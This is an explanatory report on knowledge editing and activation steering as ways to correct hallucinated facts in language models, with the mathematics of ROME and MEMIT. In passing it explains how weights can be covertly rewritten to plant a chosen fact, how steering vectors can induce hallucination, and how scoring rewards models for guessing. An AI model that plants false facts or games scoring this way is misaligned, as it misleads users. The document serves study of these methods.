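# Knowledge editing and representation editing as ways to reduce hallucinations in large language models

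## What are knowledge editing and representation editing?

Knowledge editing and representation editing are two families of techniques for changing a large language model's answers without retraining it from scratch. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Training sets the network's weights, which are billions of numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Knowledge editing changes some of these weights so that the model answers differently about one chosen fact from then on. Representation editing keeps the weights as they are and changes the intermediate results that the network computes while it answers.

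Researchers have tried knowledge editing and representation editing to reduce hallucination, the tendency of large language models to state falsehoods as fluently as truths. A developer could also remove a wrong fact by correcting the training text and retraining the model from scratch, but doing that for every error would be too expensive.

### Hallucination

Psychologists use "hallucination" for the perception of something that is not there. Computer scientists borrowed the word for generated text that lacks support, and they have disagreed ever since about what the support has to be. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, separate factual errors from contradictions of a supplied text. Crediting Thomas Edison with the first practical telephone is a factual error. A model contradicts a supplied text if, for example, it summarizes a paragraph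 that places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa and says the source is in mountain ranges. A reader needs some knowledge of history to catch the mistake about Edison, but can catch the one about the Nile by checking the paragraph.

In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) propose limiting the term "hallucination" to output that is inconsistent with the training data or the prompt. In one of their examples, a user asks about the latest Summer Olympics, and a model whose training data end in September 2023 describes the Tokyo games of 2021. By the end of 2024 that answer was wrong, since Paris had hosted the games, but it agrees with the training data, so they classify it as a failure of factuality rather than a hallucination. Their reason is partly practical. A model that declines to answer avoids hallucinating but still leaves the user's question unanswered,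 so one remedy may not solve both problems.

Researchers define "hallucination" differently. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a 2026 survey, still lists conflict with world knowledge as a type of hallucination, whereas *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) distinguishes hallucination from factuality. Here, a hallucination is any false statement that a model presents as fact, whether or not its training data supported it. This includes outdated answers, which are among the errors knowledge editing was meant to correct and can mislead users even when they match an old web page. The text specifies when it means a contradiction of a supplied document.

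### The parts of a transformer

The models discussed here are transformers, neural networks that process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers.

Layers do not replace the vector that they receive. Each one reads it, computes something and adds the result, so that a token's vector accumulates contributions on its way up. This running sum is the residual stream. If *h*ₗ stands for a token's vector after layer *l*, then, leaving out some rescaling steps,

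*h*ₗ = *h*ₗ₋₁ + *a*ₗ + *m*ₗ

where *a*ₗ comes from the layer's attention heads and *m*ₗ from its MLP (short for multilayer perceptron).

Attention heads carry information from one token to another. For each token, a head computes how much to take from each earlier token's vector and adds the resulting mixture to the token's own vector. In the question "Who is the Chief Scientist of OpenAI?", heads can bring information about the company and the job to the end of the question, where the answer begins. The MLP works on one token's vector at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer one, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and uses a second matrix to return the vector to its original length. Many editing methods look for facts in these matrices.

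After the last layer, the network converts the last token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again to get the next. Whether the answer to the question about OpenAI starts with "Ilya" or "Jakub" depends on which name has the higher probability at that point, and on some randomness in the choice.

A model's weights are the entries of its matrices. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every user and every question. Activations are the numbers the model computes from a particular input, including the vectors in the residual stream, and they have no further use after the conversation ends. Here, a representation means the vector of activations that the model computes for a token at a given layer.

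### One error, two interventions

*Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the benchmark HalluEditBench, has an example that shows the difference. A user asks a model who the chief scientist of OpenAI is, and the model names Ilya Sutskever. That was correct until 14 May 2024, when OpenAI (2024) announced that Sutskever was leaving and that Jakub Pachocki would take over. Pachocki still held the post in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

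Knowledge editing represents a fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object. For example, an edit to (OpenAI, chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever) keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object with Jakub Pachocki. An editing algorithm computes a change to some of the model's weights that should make it produce the new name, using a formula that varies by method, and saves the result. The model then runs as before, with no extra step when it answers, and every user of that copy gets the edited association until someone changes the weights again.

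The request has to contain the right answer, so someone must notice the error and look up Pachocki's name before the algorithm can start. The edit targets this one association. If the model also gives an outdated name for the head of another company, that error needs its own edit.

Representation editing is much less specific than knowledge editing. Its most common form is steering, which *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov et al., 2026) breaks down into three steps. The developer picks a concept, computes a vector for the concept's direction among the model's activations, and adds that vector to the activations at certain layers while the model generates text. One way to get the vector is to run the model on contrasting prompts, such as "Truthful" and "Deceptive", and subtract one set of activations from the other. If *h* is the original activation, *v* is the steering vector,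 and α is a number that sets the vector's strength, the model continues its computation from *h* + α*v* instead of *h*.

Such a vector pushes the model towards true answers in general, without referring to OpenAI or Pachocki. The developer can leave it on for every question and does not need a list of facts to correct. If the training data included reports from after May 2024, so that the weights link both names to the post, the vector might lead the model to answer Pachocki. If the training data ended earlier, the weights do not link Pachocki to the post, and a general-purpose vector is a poor way to create that link. Much of the comparison between the two methods depends on whether the error is a recall failure, where the right fact is in the weights but the question does not bring it out, or an encoding failure, where the fact is not in the weights.

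Steering is also easy to undo. It lasts only while the software keeps adding the vector, and a developer can change α or switch the vector off between questions. Ostermann and colleagues count this reversibility among steering's main attractions and describe changes made by fine-tuning (further training of the weights) as hard to reverse. The contrast is weaker for knowledge editing, since anyone who kept a copy of the old weights can restore them. However, a copy offers no convenient way to remove one edit from a sequence of several hundred.

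Knowledge editing requires reading and overwriting the model's weights. Representation editing requires reading the model's activations and inserting new values while it runs, which in practice means running the model on one's own machines or working for the company that does. Customers who only send text to a commercial model and get text back ordinarily can't use either method.

Such a customer can still write a better prompt, and researchers compare knowledge editing and representation editing with two techniques that change only the prompt. In-context editing adds the new fact to the prompt ("The chief scientist of OpenAI is Jakub Pachocki"). Retrieval finds relevant text in a database or on the web and adds it to the prompt before the model answers.

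### Where the terms overlap

The literature does not draw these boundaries consistently. HalluEditBench compares seven "knowledge editing" techniques, but two of them, in-context editing and GRACE, leave the original weights unchanged. GRACE keeps a separate store of corrections, which its developers call a codebook. When a question about an edited fact arrives, GRACE uses a stored value to adjust what one layer passes to the next. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) defines model editing, another name for knowledge editing, as a direct update of the model's parameters, but the example in its comparison of techniques relies on memory modules. Both works treat a method that replaces a fact as knowledge editing, wherever the replacement is stored.

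The term "representation editing" is used just as broadly. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Iter-AHMCL*, apply it to a procedure that first trains two versions of a model, a "positive" one trained to hallucinate less and a "negative" one trained to hallucinate more. The procedure then fine-tunes the model itself so that its representations move towards those of the positive version and away from those of the negative one. The representations change because this fine-tuning changes the model's weights.

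This report defines the two terms by mechanism. Knowledge editing means changing a model's weights to replace a chosen fact, and it includes fine-tuning on that fact. Representation editing means changing activations during computation without changing the original weights. A developer can use training to find the steering vector, as long as the model's own weights do not change. By this definition, the procedure of Wu and colleagues is a form of fine-tuning. GRACE is hard to classify because it aims to edit knowledge but intervenes on activations; this report classifies it below as a memory-based method. In-context editing keeps its name, although it changes only the prompt.

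### How researchers score a correction

A model that has learned to reply "Jakub Pachocki" to one particular sentence may not have learned a fact it can use. Researchers therefore test it further, and four measures recur in the literature under these or similar names.

| Measure | Question to the model | Answer that counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Who is the Chief Scientist of OpenAI? | Jakub Pachocki |
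| Generalisation | Which person holds the post of chief scientist at OpenAI? | Jakub Pachocki |
| Portability | Where is the Chief Scientist of OpenAI born? | Poland (before the edit: Russia) |
| Locality | Who is the CEO of OpenAI? | The same answer as before the edit |

Efficacy, which some papers call reliability, is the share of edited questions that the model answers correctly after editing. Huang and colleagues' HalluEditBench uses only questions that the model got wrong before editing, so the score starts from zero and any gain comes from corrected answers.

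Generalisation tests whether the correction holds when the question takes another form. The benchmark includes rephrased, yes-or-no, multiple-choice and reversed questions. A reversed question here would give Pachocki's name and ask for the company. Reversed questions are demanding because the edit request goes from the company to the person.

Portability tests whether the model can reason from the corrected fact to other facts. The birthplace question takes two steps, from the post to the person and from the person to the country, and the benchmark includes questions with up to six. A correct answer does not prove that the model reasoned through these steps, since it may have memorised the answer to the longer question. The model can also answer wrongly even if the edit worked, because its weights may hold no information about Pachocki's birthplace.

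Locality is the share of unrelated questions whose answers stay the same after the edit. HalluEditBench picks questions about the same subject, such as the one about the CEO, where an edit to facts about OpenAI might plausibly change the answer. An unchanged answer counts as a success even if it is wrong. That is reasonable for an edit to a single fact, which isn't meant to change other answers. It fits representation editing less well, since a truth-directed steering vector is supposed to change wrong answers wherever they occur. If the model had also named the wrong CEO and the vector corrected it, the locality score would go down.

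## Why do language models state false facts, and when is the right one already stored?

Lamba and colleagues sort the causes of hallucination by whether they arise in the training data, during training, or while the model answers. To choose a remedy, a developer also needs to know whether the model never stored the fact (an encoding failure) or stored it but failed to retrieve it (a recall failure).

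### Facts that training leaves out or gets wrong

Some facts never appear in the training text, or appear too rarely for the model to learn them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 600 billion parameters, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. The conflicting dates suggest that the model had stored no date, since it would probably have repeated a wrong date learned from the text.

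A birthday follows no pattern, so a model cannot work it out from other knowledge. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on the error rate for arbitrary facts of this kind. The bound applies to a base model, which has learned to predict text and has had no further training. Let *N* be the number of training examples, each pairing a question with a response, and let *sr* be the number of questions that receive an answer exactly once, divided by *N*. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

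err ≥ *sr* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. The third term shrinks as *N* grows. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's confidence differs from the frequencies in the training data, and is usually small in a base model. If 20% of the birthday facts in a very large training text occur only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

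In a large sample, the share of items that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. So if many birthdays appear only once in the training text, many other people's birthdays probably don't appear at all. When someone asks for one of these missing birthdays, a base model gives a date, because it imitates its training text, where the answer to such a question is usually a date.

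The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, but real text does, and base models reproduce some of them. According to Kalai and colleagues, later training removes certain of these errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Outdated text also leads models to state false facts, although it was correct when written. In both cases, the weights store the wrong answer.

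### Encoded facts and known facts

One wrong answer is not enough to tell whether a model hasn't stored a fact or has stored it but can't recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) therefore test each fact with several prompts, some of which closely resemble the page from which the model probably learned it. One of their facts comes from the Wikipedia article on Love and Money, a Scottish band that bassist Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again.

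To test whether a model encodes this fact, they give it the article's text up to the point where Paterson's name should come. In one prompt the model continues the sentence, and in the other it answers a question placed after the same text. The model produces eight responses to each prompt, and the prompt's grade is *c*/(*c* + *i*), where *c* is the number of correct responses and *i* the number of incorrect ones. Partly correct responses and those that attempt no answer do not count. The model *encodes* the fact if at least one prompt has a grade above 0.5.

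To *know* the fact, the model must answer four questions without seeing the article, each with a grade above 0.5. Two direct questions ask for the bassist and two reverse questions ask for the band. Each pair has one question in the article's wording and one in conversational wording. Calderon and colleagues ask these questions both with and without "thinking", their term for intermediate text that a model generates before its final answer. They always test encoding without thinking, because a model might otherwise work out a fact that is not stored in its weights.

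Their benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the facts from Wikipedia and wrote the questions, and an automatic check with Google Search discarded questions that had more than one answer. The researchers then manually reviewed 237 facts on which four leading models had all failed at least one question, and dropped 43 as faulty. They collected more than four million responses from 13 Google and OpenAI models and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade them. A second grader based on GPT-5 agreed with Gemini's grades on 98.2% of a sample.

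Each fact then falls into one of five profiles for each model. The table gives the shares for four of the models.

| Profile | Meaning | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | The model neither encodes nor knows the fact | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% | 85.2% |
| Recall failure | It encodes the fact but does not know it, even with thinking | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
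| Direct recall | It encodes the fact and knows it without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| Recall with thinking | It encodes the fact but knows it only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Inference without encoding | It does not encode the fact but knows it with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encode 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro encodes but fails to recall 26% of all the facts, and GPT-5 34% (the paper's introduction puts the range at 25–33%). Size helps with storage more than with access. From the smallest to the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models, encoding failures fall from 85% to 23%, while recall failures rise from 13% to 32%.

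These figures also give a rough idea of how often leading models are wrong without search. Even with thinking, Gemini 3 Pro fails the test for knowing on about 12% of the facts and GPT-5 on about 16%. The error rate on a single question would be lower, because a fact fails if even one of its four questions has a bad result.

#### Rare facts and reversed questions

Recall failures are most common for obscure facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the obscure facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the obscure ones and 84.6% of the popular ones.

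This can be reconciled with the account of Kalai and colleagues, who trace errors on rare facts to gaps in the training text, because the two groups mean different things by "rare". WikiProfile's rare facts come from seldom-read Wikipedia articles, and developers are likely to favour Wikipedia in training. It does not test facts such as a birthday that appears in one obituary, which are much less likely to be stored in the weights.

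Recall also depends on the direction of the question. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it encoded when the questions were direct and 74% when they were reversed. Researchers call this weakness the reversal curse, and a common explanation is that training on "A is B" does not teach a model that B is A. Calderon and colleagues doubt this explanation because the disadvantage disappeared in multiple-choice versions of the same questions. For nine of the 13 models, reversed questions were easier than direct ones in that format. They conclude that the models have the association in both directions but cannot always produce the answer.

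The experiment does not fully support their conclusion. A multiple-choice question about Bobby Paterson's band lists Love and Money as an option, so the model can go from the band to its bassist, the direction in which it learned the fact. It could therefore choose correctly without any link from Paterson to the band.

#### What thinking recovers

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that the model encoded but did not know directly, and fewer than 20% of the facts it did not encode. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that thinking mainly helps a model reach what its weights already hold. These models also gave correct answers more consistently across their eight responses. That would not happen under another explanation the researchers considered, that the extra text simply produced more varied answers, one of which was bound to be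 right.

The Gemma 3 models had no such training. Prompting them to reason step by step made them more likely to give the right answer at least once, but less likely to give it every time. Training for thinking may explain the difference between the model families, although they also differ in size and other ways.

#### How far the results reach

WikiProfile covers encyclopedic facts, so the 95–98% figure may not apply to a company's internal records or to people without a Wikipedia page. The benchmark also excludes all facts that change over time, so it cannot measure how often a model stores outdated ones.

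The evidence is also purely behavioural. Calderon and colleagues chose this approach because outsiders cannot inspect the weights of GPT-5 or Gemini, but the results therefore do not locate any fact inside a model. A passage of roughly 100 words may also help the model in ways that a question alone does not, even though the researchers tried to exclude answers that a model could guess from it.

Some of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from the definitions, because a model counts as encoding a fact if it passes one of two tests, but counts as knowing it only if it passes all four of four. The definitions don't explain the whole gap, since even on the direct questions alone, GPT-5 failed to recall about 17% of the facts it encoded.

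### Confabulation and semantic illusion

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, also look for facts that a model holds but fails to produce, without giving it a passage to continue. When the model answers a question wrongly, they ask the question again in up to 30 paraphrases, varying the instructions and randomness settings. None of these changes adds information about the answer.

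If any attempt produces the right answer, Kim and colleagues call the original error a *semantic illusion*. The name comes from a trick question in psychology. People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark tend to answer "two", although they know that it was Noah's ark. If every attempt fails and the model never expresses doubt, the error is a *confabulation*, a clinical word for false accounts that patients give to fill gaps in memory. If no attempt is right but at least one produces a reply such as "I don't know", Kim and colleagues classify the case as expressed uncertainty rather than hallucination. Simhi and colleagues similarly distinguish hallucinations where the model knows the right answer from those where it doesn't.

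Kim and colleagues applied the test to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, two small open models, with trivia and other short factual questions. When they asked the models only for an answer, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. This suggests that small models also hold many facts they fail to produce.

The 62% probably overstates how often the model has stored the right answer, because one correct response is enough to count. For the median question with a semantic illusion, Gemma answered about one paraphrase in six correctly and Llama about one in eight. Some of these successes may be lucky guesses, especially where a question has few plausible answers. The confabulation rate can overstate how often the answer is missing, because more paraphrases can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse. Kim and colleagues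 therefore treat it as an upper limit on inaccessible knowledge. A fact might count as a confabulation even if the model could complete it when given the surrounding Wikipedia article, because no paraphrase includes the article.

The two studies appear to disagree about the effect of wording, but they measure different things. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests comparing the article's wording with conversational wording and found no significant difference. Both studies tested Gemma 3 12B, so the choice of models cannot fully explain the disagreement. If a new wording fixes some answers and spoils as many others, the average stays the same, but a search through 30 wordings will still find the ones that help. Recall on a single question can therefore depend on wording even if neither style is better overall.

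### Rewards for guessing

When a fact is missing or inaccessible, a model could decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues attribute the wrong answers models give instead to the way developers test them. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with even a small chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. A model that always guesses will therefore rank above one with the same knowledge that says "I don't know" when it is unsure.

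Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, allows partial credit, but that reply may still score lower than a passable answer that contains a hallucination.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right then expects a score of

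*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points. An answer that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of −1, so the model does better to decline.

Training on human preferences can create the same incentive. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a model earns more reward for inventing a plausible answer than for admitting it does not know. However, Kalai and colleagues cite work in which this training reduced hallucinations.

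The arithmetic behind the scoring argument is sound, but Kalai and colleagues do not report an experiment in which changing the scoring produced a model that hallucinated less. Kim and colleagues offer some indirect support. When they told the model it could say "I don't know" if uncertain, confabulations fell from 36% to 4% of errors and expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. However, a question could move from confabulation to expressed uncertainty if the model admitted doubt in just one of its many attempts, so the models may still have guessed most of the time. DeepSeek-V3 gave its three birthdays even though the prompt asked it to answer only if it knew.

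### When a name seems familiar

Research on activations offers another explanation of why a model answers when it should decline. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it got them all wrong. They then analysed the activations with sparse autoencoders, small networks that break an activation vector into a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions correspond to a recognisable concept.

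Across all four categories, some directions were active almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown ones. "Michael Jordan" activated a known-entity direction, while the misspelled "Michael Joordan" activated an unknown-entity direction. The directions separated known from unknown entities most clearly in the middle layers.

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these directions affect the answer by adding them to the residual stream, as in steering (*h* + α*v*). They asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. The model declined to answer almost every time when they added the unknown-entity direction. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals slightly. In one example, the model declined a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but made up an answer when the known-entity direction was added.

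The unknown-entity direction works partly by weakening the attention heads that normally carry a subject's attributes to the end of the question. Steering in these experiments required adding vectors about twice as long as the residual stream's own vector. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) report a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They used a more interpretable approximation of the model to trace how its internal features influence one another and the output. According to the explanation quoted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, the model has "default" circuits that make it decline to answer, and features for familiar things switch these circuits off. A hallucination can occur when a name is familiar enough to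 switch off the refusal but the weights lack the fact requested.

The researchers tested this by injecting a signal of familiarity into Claude. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, Claude had declined to answer a question about Michael Batkin, an invented person, but began to hallucinate after the injection. This shows that the mechanism can cause a hallucination, but not how many ordinary hallucinations it causes. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their examples as selected successes.

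### What each kind of error calls for

When a model lacks a fact or has stored a wrong one, the developer has to supply the right one, either by writing it into the weights or by putting it in the prompt, where it may conflict with what the weights store. Kim and colleagues compared 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Only the methods that used outside knowledge corrected a substantial share of the confabulations they detected. That share was still low, about 20%, perhaps because the added text often lacked the fact the model needed.

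For a recall failure, the developer can instead try to improve access to what the model has already stored. Seven of the methods, which all rely on estimates of the model's uncertainty, corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected but only 4% of the confabulations. Having the model think before it answers can also improve access, but it takes more computation. An edit could also write the stored fact in again. Developers often don't test which remedy they need. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers on hallucination. In 15% of them, researchers concluded that a model needed outside knowledge, usually without checking whether rewording the question or changing the settings would be enough.

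A model should abstain when it would otherwise guess, and the developer does not need to know the right answer to make it do so. A scoring rule with penalties is meant to encourage abstention during training, and the unknown-entity direction can produce it in a finished model. But a developer can apply abstention too widely. For example, the vector that made Gemma 2 2B decline questions about unknown entities also made it decline one about a famous basketball player.

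## How does knowledge editing change a fact in the weights?

A knowledge-editing method has to determine which of several billion weights to change, and by how much, to make a model answer "Jakub Pachocki" instead of "Ilya Sutskever". The most widely studied methods treat part of a layer as a memory of facts about subjects. Researchers call these locate-then-edit methods because they pick the layer or layers to change and then solve an equation for the change. Other methods train a layer on the new fact, train a second network to compute the change, or store the correction in extra weights alongside the originals.

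### An MLP layer as a memory

In the memory view, the lengthened vector inside an MLP is a key, *k*, which identifies the subject the model is processing. The MLP's second matrix, *W*, turns this key into a value, *v* = *Wk*, which the layer adds to the residual stream. When the model processes "OpenAI", the key represents the company, and the value carries some of the information associated with it, perhaps including the name of its chief scientist.

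Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, took this view from 1970s research on linear associative memories, in which a single matrix stores many pairs of vectors. They assume that training has produced a matrix *W* that minimizes the sum of squared differences between *WK* and *V*, where the columns of *K* are the keys and the columns of *V* are the matching values.

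*W* stores all its pairs in the same numbers, so an edit can't replace the name stored for OpenAI separately, as it could in a database. *W* holds many more keys than a key has dimensions, so the keys overlap. *Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows that looking up a key therefore returns a weighted mixture of the stored values. An edit adds a change to *W* large enough to outweigh the old value, and the same change affects every key that overlaps with the edited one.

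### Causal tracing

Before editing anything, Meng and colleagues tried to find which layers recall a fact. They studied GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, using a procedure they call causal tracing. The procedure runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the researchers save all of the model's activations.
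2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model loses information about which building the prompt describes and will probably give a wrong answer.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but put back one saved vector, for one token at one layer. The computation then continues from there.

If restoring a vector makes "Seattle" likely again, that vector carries information about the answer. Its indirect effect is the probability of the right answer in the restored run minus the probability in the corrupted run. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the vector for the last token of the subject at layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the MLP contributions at that token recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with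 1.6 for attention.

Meng and colleagues then repeated the restoration while keeping the MLPs' output at that token corrupted. Vectors from higher layers kept most of their effect, but those from the lowest layers lost theirs because the MLPs above them could no longer turn the name into information about the subject. From this, they concluded that MLPs in the middle layers supply a subject's attributes while the model processes the last token of its name. Attention heads in later layers then copy this information to the end of the prompt.

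### ROME

Meng and colleagues built Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) on these findings. ROME changes the matrix *W* in one middle layer, but first it needs a key for the subject and a value for the new fact.

#### Computing the key

To find the key for OpenAI, ROME runs the model on short texts that end with the company's name and records the vector that enters *W* at the last token of the name. The vector varies with the words that come before, so ROME averages it over 50 random openings of two to ten tokens:

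*k*∗ = (1/*N*) Σⱼ *k*(*x*ⱼ + *s*)

Here *s* is the subject, *x*ⱼ is one of the *N* openings, and *k*(·) is the vector recorded for that text.

#### Finding the value

There is no table that gives the vector for "its chief scientist is Jakub Pachocki", so ROME searches for one. It replaces the MLP's output at the last subject token with a trial vector *z* and adjusts *z* to minimise

(1/*N*) Σⱼ −log P_z(*o*∗ | *x*ⱼ + *p*) + D_KL(P_z(· | *p*′) ‖ P(· | *p*′))

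The first term shrinks as the new answer, *o*∗, becomes more likely after the prompt *p*. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much *z* changes the model's predicted probabilities for a prompt *p*′ of the form "OpenAI is a". It is included to preserve the model's information about what OpenAI is. The best *z* becomes the value *v*∗, and no weight has changed yet.

ROME computes *k*∗ from the subject alone, so the model uses much the same key for OpenAI whether a question concerns its chief scientist, its CEO or its headquarters. *v*∗ then replaces everything that the layer used to add for the company. The penalty on "OpenAI is a" protects the other facts only indirectly, so questions about the same subject, such as who OpenAI's CEO is, are a demanding test of locality.

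#### Changing the matrix

ROME now looks for a new matrix *W*′ that returns *v*∗ for the key *k*∗ and otherwise disturbs the stored pairs as little as possible. In mathematical terms, it minimises ‖*W*′*K* − *V*‖² subject to *W*′*k*∗ = *v*∗. The solution is

*W*′ = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ, with Λ = (*v*∗ − *Wk*∗) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ*k*∗)

*v*∗ − *Wk*∗ is the difference between the value the edit requires and the value the layer currently produces. *C* is *KK*ᵀ, the covariance of the keys (without subtracting their mean), which measures how strongly the stored keys use each direction. Nobody has a list of the keys a model learned in training, so Meng and colleagues estimate *C* by running the model on Wikipedia text. The change to *W* is a column vector times a row vector, so all its rows are multiples of the same row. Such a matrix has rank one, which gives the method its name.

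#### A two-dimensional example

Keys with two entries are enough to show what *C* does, though real keys have thousands. Let *W* be the 2×2 identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. Let *C* be the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 4, which is the covariance for a layer that has stored the key (1, 0) once and the key (0, 1) four times. The edit should make the key *k*∗ = (1, 1) return the value *v*∗ = (3, 1).

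- The gap is *v*∗ − *Wk*∗ = (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0).
- Dividing each entry of the key by the matching entry of *C* gives *C*⁻¹*k*∗ = (1, 0.25).
- The denominator is (*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ*k*∗ = 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so Λ = (1.6, 0).
- The change to *W* has the rows (1.6, 0.4) and (0, 0).

The table compares this edit with one that ignores the covariance by setting *C* to the identity.

| Key | Output before the edit | Output after, with *C* = diag(1, 4) | Output after, with *C* = identity |
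|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the edited key | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| (0, 1), the common key | (0, 1) | (0.4, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0), the rare key | (1, 0) | (2.6, 0) | (2, 0) |

Both edits give the requested value. Using the covariance reduces the common key's movement from 1 to 0.4 but increases the rare key's from 1 to 1.6. The total squared disturbance over the five stored keys falls from 5 to 3.2. An edit could therefore disturb a fact about a seldom-mentioned subject more than a fact about a familiar one, if the seldom-mentioned subject's key lies mainly in directions that few other keys use.

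#### Which other keys the edit reaches

The formula also shows how much of an edit reaches any other key *k*. Its output moves by the gap, *v*∗ − *Wk*∗, multiplied by

*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*∗ / (*k*∗ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*∗)

For the key (0, 1) in the example, this fraction is 0.25/1.25, or 0.2, so the shift is 0.2 times the gap of 2, or 0.4. Yan and colleagues call the numerator the whitened similarity of the two keys. For an ideal edit, this similarity would be high between different names for the same subject, so that the correction applies to all of them, and close to zero between different subjects.

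They found that the keys of Llama 2 often fail on both counts. On a scale where the original key scores 1, keys for rephrased subjects generally scored below 0.4. In one example, an edit that moves Slovenia to Antarctica fails when the prompt calls the country "Republic of Slovenia". Placing a long, unrelated passage before the prompt produced scores between 0.2 and 0.9. Yet the keys for two different people, Michael Jordan and Kobe Bryant, overlapped. To fix this, they add a module that learns to give different names for one subject similar keys, so that edits no longer rely on the keys the model computes by itself.

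ROME also edits a fact in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. This is because when Seattle comes first in the prompt, the model uses the key for Seattle rather than the one for the Space Needle.

*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how investigators can use the update's rank-one pattern to help identify the edited layer, and the edited matrix to infer which relation the edit concerned.

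### MEMIT

ROME inserts one fact at a time, and its edits interfere with one another when a developer applies many in a row. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, applied 10,000 edits to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. After editing with ROME, the model answered 21.0% of the edited questions correctly, down from 26.4% before any edit. With their own method, MEMIT, it answered 96.7% correctly.

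MEMIT can insert thousands of facts in one calculation because it drops a requirement. According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), ROME and MEMIT pursue the same two goals, preserving old pairs and storing new ones. ROME demands that the edited key return exactly the new value, while MEMIT counts any remaining gap as an error and minimises it along with the damage to the old pairs. The change to one layer is then

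Δ = *RK*₁ᵀ(*C*₀ + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Each column of *K*₁ is the key of a new fact, and the matching column of *R* is the wanted value minus the current one. *C*₀ is λ times the covariance of the existing keys, and a typical value of λ is 15,000. Raising λ protects the old pairs more but gives the new facts less influence.

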